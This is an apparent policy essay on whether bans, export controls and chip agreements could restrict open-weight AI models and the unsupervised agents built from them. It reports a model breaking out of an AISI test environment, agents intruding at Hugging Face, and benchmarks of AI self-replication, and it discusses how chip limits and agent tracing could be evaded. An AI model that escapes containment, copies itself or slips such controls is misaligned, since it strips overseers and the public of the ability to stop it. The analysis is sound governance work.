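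LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would let states keep stricter laws. Any bill that hasn't passed expires when the new Congress meets in January. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects new efforts to regulate frontier models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because Trump will still be president.

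An earlier Senate bill was stricter about publication. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 proposal to require federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to give testers any weights, code and training data they asked for. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and Biometric Update explains that deployment would include open-source release. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. This is close to requiring a licence to publish, and it would need the protections that Vagle recommends.

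Two other proposals show how poorly such laws fit weights. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology developed in China. Read literally, the proposal would have made it a crime for an American to download DeepSeek's R1, which was freely available online. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so unless the final text excludes such copies, the bill would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model it covers.

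### What a recall means in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates companies that put AI on the European market. It exempts developers of open-source general models from some paperwork, such as preparing technical documents for regulators, but they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some users to sign a separate commercial agreement, so Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify.

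The exemption doesn't cover general models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models based on their capabilities. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are public. Kimi K3 would pass the 10^25 threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, so the European law probably covers it even though the FRONTIER Act would not. By Epoch AI's estimates, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 fall below both laws' thresholds.

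If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal means the developer stops supplying the product. Recall, as the Act defines it for AI systems, means getting a product back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

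A recall order makes sense for an app that contacts its maker's server every day. A developer that has published a model's weights could take down its own pages and ask hosts to delete the files, but it couldn't reach private copies. The order could therefore require only reasonable efforts, not success, and a company could obey it fully while the model continued to circulate.

The Act places few obligations on people who convert a model. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a general model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is roughly 370,000 times the computation Pan and colleagues used to train their agent on recorded runs. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so running an unsupervised agent on a private computer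 may break no rule until the agent does something that is already a crime, such as fraud.

### What earlier takedowns achieved

After somebody leaked the first Llama model in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices under American copyright law, which protects hosts from liability if they promptly remove the file. GitHub took down a program that downloaded the leaked weights, but people kept sharing the weights through BitTorrent. Within weeks, programmers had the model running on laptops, and Stanford researchers had fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Businesses seem to have been more cautious, because Meta's licence barred commercial use. Many adopted Llama 2 after Meta released it that July under a licence that allowed commercial use.

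Copyright takedown notices would be a poor tool for a regulator. Only the copyright owner or its agent can send one, and a company that has published its weights under an open licence has given everyone permission to copy them. It is also unclear whether anyone holds copyright in weights, since a machine produces the numbers.

Film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting DeCSS, a small program from 1999 that removed the copy protection from DVDs. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program or linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did. Opponents printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem, and anyone can still find the program today.

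The studios did much better against companies. In 2004 a judge ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular DVD-copying software, and the firm closed that year. Five years later, another judge blocked a similar product from the software company RealNetworks. People willing to look for the tools could still copy DVDs, but no large company built a lasting business on DVD copying in the United States.

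The government acted against the printed gun within days, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and other sites kept copies. The takedown did stop Defense Distributed from openly publishing new designs for several years, while other people continued to design guns and share the files.

Weights are larger than these files. The DeCSS code fits on a T-shirt, while the compressed Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. It would take about 31 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and few people could run it. A ban on hosting would therefore be more effective against the largest models than it was against DeCSS. But a 4-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B takes less than half an hour to download over the same connection, so the ban would lose nearly all of this advantage against models that run at home.

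### Deterring companies without stopping every copy

A ban can change what companies do even if it removes no private copies. Suppose the fine for distributing a forbidden model is $1 million. A company that publishes under its own name is almost certain to be caught, so it expects to pay the full amount. If an anonymous uploader has one chance in 10,000 of being caught, the expected fine is $100. Raising the fine to $100 million would raise the uploader's expected fine to only $10,000, and an uploader who was caught probably couldn't pay the full amount.

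Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that criminals wouldn't necessarily find it easy to get a banned model, because they would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, and an American ban can reach both. He compares the objection that only outlaws would have open models to the slogan that if guns are banned, only outlaws will have guns. He says governments have banned guns anyway and made people safer. The comparison fits hosts better than users, because anyone who has the weights can copy them for free, whereas every gun has to be manufactured.

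A government may not need a ban to deter companies from using open-weight models. The Stack quotes an OpenAI executive who suggested that government agencies could issue "soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. A hospital's lawyers might then reject a Chinese model even though it was legal. But such guidance would mostly drive away careful users, who are the least likely to run an agent without supervision. OpenAI would also gain customers.

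A broad ban would be expensive for such users too. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders in the network of the startup investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products. It also raises the question of how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, or to a model that an American startup has improved. Rules that allow only tool AI would raise the same questions. A ban on every derivative would force thousands of small companies to replace their products, but exempting improved versions would let a distributor change a forbidden model slightly and publish it again.

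*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like and whether it could be enforced. A workable ban would probably leave downloading and possession legal. It would require a licence to publish general models above a set level of measured ability, order hosts to remove specific models named by the regulator, and set penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. Police could still use possession of a banned model as evidence in hacking or fraud cases, without searching the homes of people who had only downloaded one.

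A ban on distributing weights would help a tool-only regime most by preventing future releases. Training a leading model takes a company with money, staff and chips, and the law deters such companies well. The regime would still have to tolerate agents built from models that are already public.

Meyers and his co-authors also ask how a ban would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run digital services without depending on foreign companies. Lawfare reports that shortly after the order against Anthropic, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. An American order to Hugging Face could make such models harder for Brazilians to find, but it could not force Brazil to stop publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. When Uren wrote in July, Beijing was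 only considering export limits on open weights. Developers that American law bars from publishing their weights may therefore have competitors abroad that are free to publish theirs.

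## States that do not take part and releases from abroad

A country that bans the publication of general models restrains only its own developers. If a company elsewhere publishes a comparable model, people in the first country can download it. Nuclear treaties have this problem to a lesser degree, because a state that builds a bomb outside a treaty doesn't make copies available to the public.

Suppose developers in country i could publish a model of ability c_i, but their government allows only models up to a level r_i. The best new model that people anywhere can download then has ability

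max over all countries of min(c_i, r_i)

Suppose American developers could publish a model that scores 100 on some test, Chinese developers one that scores 95, and French developers one that scores 80. If only the United States sets a limit, at 50, the best model available to the public is the Chinese one. If China adopts the same limit, the best available model is the French one. A regime can lower the score of the best public model by persuading more governments to set limits, which lowers r, or by denying countries without limits the means to train strong models, which lowers c.

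### Who can train a strong model and who can only host one

China currently matters most for open weights. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* notes that the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies since 2025. In July 2026, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributed practically all up-to-date open-weight models to Chinese developers. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore hardly have reduced the capabilities available to the public. A Chinese ban would have reduced them to the level of the best American open models, and a ban in both countries to the level of models from companies such as Mistral in France and LG in South Korea.

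Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt progress toward superintelligence, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

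Many other governments fund national language models, but a lot of these start from someone else's weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 language-model projects. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 start from scratch, 19 start from an open-weight model and 4 do both. Models built from scratch are not necessarily good.

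Most of these governments are probably held back by a lack of experienced researchers, good data and money for experiments that fail, rather than by a lack of computation. Kimi K2.5 took roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the efficiency and rental prices used earlier, a run of that size takes about 3.5 million GPU-hours and costs $7 million to $14 million, and about 1,600 H100s could finish it in three months. Many governments could afford that. Published methods supply some of what they lack, so the number of countries that could train a strong general model is probably larger than the number that have.

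Hosting an open-weight model is much easier than training one. Three servers with eight H100s each can run Kimi K3, and anybody with a large enough disk can offer the files for download. A country that only hosts models can't improve the best one available, but it can keep a model online after other countries order their own hosts to delete it.

### Washington restricts closed models

The first big government restrictions of 2026 applied to closed models. Dawn reported that OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new model, GPT-5.6, after the June order that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Customers who had built products on these models learned that they could lose access overnight, and some began considering open models, which no government can switch off.

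It is hard to tell how many moved because of the order. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the order came only in June, closed models had been getting more expensive, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 around the same time. The order probably sped up a shift that was already under way.

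The shift lasted after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a House committee report, which found that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's users like to compare models, so they may not be typical, but its figures leave out companies that run open models on their own machines. The report also found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

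Saif Khan, a former US official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin". A government can withhold a closed model from foreigners quite easily, but doing so gives them a reason to depend on open-weight models that it can't withhold.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of bans

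The Chinese government had similar doubts about foreign access before Kimi K3 came out. On 7 July, Reuters reported that it was considering export controls on AI models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, compares this to the American controls on Anthropic. The Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes limits on foreigners' downloads of weights that would still have let them use the models as a service.

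Moonshot launched K3 nine days after the Reuters report and promised the weights by 27 July. On 16 July, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The next day, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in the city to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. A Chinese ban on open weights that week would have clashed with Xi's public support for open source.

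Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that K3 compressed a year of unresolved debate in Washington into "a single news cycle". Moonshot was accused of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and there was talk of sanctions and bans. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on national security grounds rather than all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Decoder thought the security concerns could prove valid in time, but noted that K3 still trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

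The newspaper also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which were undercutting their prices. OpenAI had signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic publicly denied ever having advocated a ban, but that doesn't rule out lobbying for milder restrictions.

American companies were still using Chinese models openly in November. The House report describes how three of them, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, choose their models. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks of Chinese models and prefers its recommendation that the United States build up its own open-weight models. That would reduce American dependence on China, but it would also add a second large supplier of the weights that a tool-only regime is meant to restrict.

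### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of exports that are banned or require a licence. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

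A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three criteria. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) identifies which models each criterion would cover.

| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training | None; the largest runs took about 2 × 10^25 | Misses models that use less computation |
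| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 | A developer can stop just short of the limit |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking and allows many measures, including performance, use, safety and training efficiency |

The second test will catch more models as models get larger. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third test could catch a small model that ranks highly on one narrow measure.

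The exemptions are generous, though. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and APIs. The rules would not cover weights that are already public. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that used its own servers could qualify for an automatic licence, as could a developer that wanted to publish its weights. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (Global Times, 2026), an opinion piece in a state newspaper, describes the automatic licence as "immediate approval upon filing".

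If officials do approve every filing, the draft hardly restricts open weights. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the process would mean in practice. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues convincingly that little changes for exporters now, but the government gains a way to slow or stop the releases whenever it chooses. Filing would give the government advance notice of each release, and officials could withdraw a promise of automatic approval much faster than they could write a new law.

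One part took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, notes that this includes licensing a model's weights for use abroad. ChinaTalk thinks the registration form may also be meant to cover open releases, because it includes a question about exports made without a contract. The requirement did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, while the ministries were still collecting comments. Because the rules would exempt weights that are already public, developers had an incentive to publish before the final version.

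The consultation closed on 15 November without an immediate decision. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated 20 November, describes the scope of the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), written for Korean companies and dated 1 December, states that the final list was still to come. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal.

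Ding and Anderson link Alibaba and Tencent's greater caution that autumn to the government's warnings. But Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, so its decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship isn't clear evidence that the draft worked.

### Safety or national advantage

The Chinese Commerce Ministry gave reasons that a supporter of a tool-only regime would like. Its spokesperson cited the danger that criminals or other groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure, and said the government wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control". There was some basis for concern, because K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AISI, although it didn't go on to attack other companies' websites.

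The draft only partly fits these reasons. It would prohibit the export of some tools for generating malicious code, and of high-performance agents used in sensitive settings such as defence. It also sets technical criteria for other agents, including how well they plan, use tools and complete tasks. A regulator who can measure those things for an export licence could use the same tests for domestic licensing, which would help a tool-only regime.

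But the rules cover only what leaves China, so companies could keep building and running such agents at home. The top-ten test is based on a model's rank, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The list also includes solar panel technology, chip designs and software that lets one training run use chips from several makers, none of which has much to do with misuse. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said one purpose was to keep core technologies from leaving the country. ChinaTalk points out that Xi treats intellectual property as part of national security, so officials may not see protecting technology and protecting security as separate motives.

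The American measures have the same limitation. The June order kept foreigners from using Anthropic's best models but did not stop Anthropic from training better ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, explains why Washington finds it hard to go further. People there told her that the United States could slow down more comfortably once it was further ahead of China, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough.

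Rules made for national advantage could still help a tool-only regime by accident. If both governments kept their best weights at home, whatever their motive, the public would get weaker models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted in June that China wouldn't want open models at the level of Mythos if such models were considered risky.

A country's interest in openness depends on whether it is ahead or behind in AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe China's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing power. They expect Beijing to settle on tiers, with free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. A country that is catching up gains users and influence by publishing its models, and has fewer secrets to lose.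 If China closed its weights, the next most capable country would have the strongest reason to publish. Rules that relied on national self-interest would therefore tend to lose the cooperation of whichever capable country was behind.

### An agreement that controls chips

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which the United States and China would form an executive council that could later admit other powerful states. They write that a halt must extend to every country, but they don't think every country has to join voluntarily. In their view, a determined coalition led by the United States and China could attract most other countries and suppress dangerous AI development in the rest.

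Its limits on training are far lower than any in force. The ban on training runs starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in the Chinese draft. The authors chose such a low number because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and guessing too high could be disastrous.

Enforcement would start with AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing ones through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Aguirre's reporting rule, by comparison, begins at about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored sites to check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Locks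 built into the chips might later allow fewer inspections.

Countries outside the coalition would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines for making them. If one of these countries worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project.

The plan mostly lowers c in the formula. A government's refusal to restrict its developers matters less if they can't train strong models. Controlling chips doesn't require every country to join, because few countries can make them. The most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan, and they depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands would help more than cooperation from a hundred countries without a chip industry. A foreign company could try to rent chips inside the coalition instead of buying them, but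 it would have to use a monitored site. The American rule of 16 November against remote access by Chinese developers is meant to close the same gap without inspectors.

### Where the agreement could fail

#### Models already released

The agreement would do little about the agents that people can build from existing weights. Even if gaming cards counted toward the limit, a person could own about 80 of them without inspection, enough to run roughly 400 small agents at once. Scher and colleagues write that the halt has to come before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because controlling how people run models would take more invasive measures. Each stronger open release therefore leaves less time to put the halt in place.

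#### Chinese chips

Chinese developers have trained models with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the threshold of the proposed ban. If China didn't join the ban, export controls couldn't take away the chips it already has or stop it from making more. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment on the American controls, doubts that the controls alone can stop China from developing advanced AI. They can slow China down, because its chipmakers still depend on foreign equipment for several steps of production. Software that combines Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips in one training run would let developers get more out of a mixed stock.

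The plan therefore needs China as a member, and Chinese factories would then be subject to inspection. The coalition would still have to persuade each side that the other had declared everything. Scher and colleagues expect each to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration and want each country to be able to verify the other independently.

#### Smuggling

About 325 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in three months. That is only 41 servers, so a holdout state wouldn't need to smuggle many chips to exceed the limit. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. This should help the coalition track new chips, but it would have to find existing ones by other means. Training superintelligence would presumably take far more than 325 chips, and a larger collection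 is harder to hide. The agreement is much better protected against a secret superintelligence project than against secret training of an ordinary general model.

#### Small clusters

A legal cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but in 18 days it could pass 10^22, the lower limit above which a run needs approval. Twenty such clusters working together could reach 10^24 in three months if they lost no time communicating. All twenty would cost about $10 million in total, and each would stay within the limit on chips.

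Better algorithms would make this worse. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then after two years one legal cluster could match today's 10^24 FLOP training run in about seven months. If it improved 16-fold a year, the cluster could do so in less than four months after only one year. The agreement's ban on some AI research is meant to prevent this, and the limit on chips can't last long without that ban.

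Some strong small models may already fit under the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 3 billion active parameters, so at six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba could have trained it on 55 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 on 36 trillion. This estimate leaves out anything the model learned from larger models, but a state that does not take part could also use open models as teachers. With a few hundred chips, such a state might publish similar agents and update them every few months.

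The coalition could hardly use its strongest measures against the release of a capable agent. Governments might risk a confrontation to stop a superintelligence they believed could kill everyone, especially if the country building it were weak. They are much less likely to impose severe sanctions, let alone use force, because a French or Korean company published a good coding agent. The agreement could keep countries that don't join far from the most dangerous systems, but people everywhere could still download capable agents trained with a modest number of chips.

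## Services that an unregulated agent still depends on

An agent that no regulator has approved still needs a copy of its weights, a computer, a network connection and, usually, money. If somebody downloads Qwen3.8-27B, removes its refusals, trains it further as an agent and uses it for online fraud, the agent will need all of these, plus accounts on other people's websites. Each is a possible chokepoint, a supply that a few identifiable parties control. Nobody has measured what share of unregulated agents use each one, but it is fairly clear which kinds of agent can avoid it.

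### A copy of the weights

The fraudster needs a hosting platform only once, to download the model. A platform such as Hugging Face could remove a forbidden model, suspend the uploader or make downloaders identify themselves. Hugging Face already lets developers require identification for individual models. But hosts have more practice at removing malware than at removing models that are too capable. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Hugging Face attack*, an unsigned article, reports that in spring 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model stole passwords from people who loaded it. Hugging Face disabled it and related uploads soon after a security company reported them, but the fake had been available for 18 hours.

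Malware is easier to police than forbidden agents, because a scanner can look for code that steals passwords and nobody defends such code. The weights of a forbidden agent look much like those of a permitted model. Removing a model from a hosting site also leaves existing copies in place, and it doesn't stop an agent from sending its own weights to new machines.

### Computing power

If the fraudster runs the agent on a gaming card at home, they need no supplier of computing power after buying the card. A fraudster who wants to run hundreds of agents will probably rent computing power.

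A cloud company knows how its customers pay, where they log in from and how many chips they use. It normally doesn't inspect the programs they run, and hospitals and banks pay for that privacy. It could require proof of identity, limit what new customers may rent, and shut down machines that are reported as the source of an attack.

American law doesn't seem to require general identity checks for cloud customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to executive orders from 2021 and 2023. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. Such a rule would affect Americans too, because a provider can't tell which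 customers are foreign without checking all of them.

The department's November 2026 rule on remote access is in force, but it targets companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. It requires a licence when a data centre gives such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, enough to run 19,000 small agents at 25 per chip. The fraudster could rent a server with eight H100s, enough for 200 agents, and use about 1% of the threshold.

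The rule makes the industry collect information that a tool-only regime would want. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask whether foreign data centres serve restricted companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Resellers make this harder, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) predicts that suppliers will need information about their customers' customers. Separately, Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* describes licences for sales to China and Macau that require the buyer to screen remote users.

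The legal basis is uncertain, though. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a new law, apparently because it thought it needed one. If a court agrees with the old advice, it could strike down the rule.

### The network connection

Nearly every harmful agent uses an internet provider at some point. The exceptions are agents that work entirely on one machine, for example by writing malware that a person then carries elsewhere.

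An internet provider can see very little of what an agent does. It knows which addresses its customer contacts and how much data passes, but encryption hides the content. An agent that reads web pages and fills in forms produces much the same traffic as a person, and a virtual private network also hides the destinations. The provider could disconnect a customer after a complaint, or match an address to a name for the police. But Chan, Wei and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that internet addresses often change and that several users may share one, so an address may not identify a particular agent. The network connection is the service an agent can least easily avoid, but it is also the least useful for finding agents. Making it more useful would require inspecting everyone's traffic closely, which would be mass surveillance.

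### Accounts and identification

The fraudster's agent has to approach its victims through services such as email, social media or online marketplaces. The companies that run these services see what the agent does on them, which the cloud company and the internet provider usually don't. The companies running the services can refuse, slow down or close its accounts.

Websites have long tried to detect automated visitors with puzzles, which Chan and colleagues call unreliable. A newer approach lets honest agents prove who runs them. In Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that the internet company Cloudflare supports, the operator creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests in a similar way since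 2025. The payment company Visa uses such signatures to help shops recognise approved shopping agents.

A valid signature shows a website who sent a request. An unsigned request could come from a person, an old program or a fraudster's agent, so signatures help the website admit known agents but do little to help it recognise unknown ones.

Chan and colleagues propose a fuller system with several parts:

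- Identity binding connects an agent to a person or company that is legally answerable for it. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when somebody has a legal claim.
- Certification lets an auditor vouch for some property of the agent, such as the tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has given it.
- An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance, to which the identity and certificates can be attached. If an agent divides a harmful job among several sub-agents, their IDs could show that they belong together.
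- An agent channel is a separate entrance to a service for automated users. During an outbreak of a self-spreading program, the service could close this entrance and leave the one for people open.

People who run unregulated agents have little reason to identify them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a scheme in which the deployer attaches an identifier to what the agent sends. The deployer of a downloaded model is whoever runs it, so a fraudster can leave the identifier out. A service could require an identifier, but only if it can tell agents from people or is willing to demand identification from people too.

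Chan and colleagues hoped that agents would choose special channels because they had trouble using websites made for humans, but warned that this trouble might not last. Agents have improved a great deal since January 2025, and much of that incentive has probably gone. A channel could still attract honest agents by being faster or allowing more requests.

Certificates can also attract dishonest applicants, who have more to gain from a badge than businesses that customers already trust. Chan and colleagues cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others.

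Adoption figures are scarce, and there don't seem to be any public ones for the share of web traffic that carries agents' signatures. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that more than 36,000 agents had registered on the Agentverse platform by March 2026. That figure comes from the platform and doesn't show how many agents were active or had a verified owner. The 760 H100s that a restricted company may rent without a licence could run about half as many agents as were registered on Agentverse.

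Services can also trace an agent after it has done something harmful. During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company had no standard way to learn from the traffic that the agents belonged to OpenAI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) says the two companies made the connection only when their investigations met. The paper calls for a protocol that would let a victim send a record of the contact to the responsible company, which would match it to a particular run. Agents wouldn't have to reveal their operators all the time. This should work well when the agent runs on a company's servers and the company keeps logs. If the agent runs on a fraudster's own computer, it is hard to see who would answer the request.

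Governments would want to trace agents too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. Participants playing American security officials needed to know who was behind the attack before they could decide on an international response.

### Money

Banks are better prepared than most websites, because the law already makes them check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. They can refuse to open an account, hold a payment or freeze a balance. Some of these measures work even if the bank never learns that an agent was involved. For example, delaying a large transfer to a new recipient protects the customer from both human and automated fraudsters. Chan and colleagues point out that mechanisms for undoing an agent's actions, unlike agent IDs, are useful even if few others adopt them.

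Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, because anybody with a secret key can hold and send it. But exchanges that convert it into ordinary money usually ask for identification. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze them, and the GENIUS Act, an American law from 2025, will require issuers to have that ability. An agent that pays for servers in bitcoin and never converts it could avoid both controls if it finds a seller who accepts bitcoin without asking for identification.

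Many agents won't need a bank account of their own. A fraudster who uses an agent can pay its bills and collect the proceeds, so the bank's checks apply to a person and work no better or worse than they do now. An agent that spreads propaganda or destroys a company's files may never handle money.

### Whether an agent could support itself

An agent without an owner depends much more on these services, because nobody will pay its bills or show a passport for it. At the rental prices used earlier, computing power would cost each of 25 small agents sharing an H100 only about $2 to $4 a day. But an agent would have to earn that money, rent the machine, install a copy of itself and avoid being shut down.

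AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests these abilities separately. The best of seven leading models had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 types of task. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model could reach 50% by succeeding in only about 7% of its attempts. The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They all failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, although AISI expected better image generators to change this soon.

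AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 covers 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world. The tests used simplified tasks, and a real agent would have to complete every stage in a row without being noticed. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four about 13% of the time.

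That judgement is now a year old, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are more capable than the models AISI tested. One of the four abilities in the tests was obtaining the model's own weights, which a closed model would have to steal from a guarded server. An open-weight model can skip that stage. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the replication success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year in Palisade Research's experiments on deliberately vulnerable machines. Real networks have defenders who look for intruders, so the 81% doesn't apply to them, but AISI's judgement is probably less reassuring than it was in 2025.

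### Once agents have spread worldwide

If self-supporting agents spread everywhere, governments would have few good ways to remove them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures the United States might take alone and quickly against an AI that threatened humanity.

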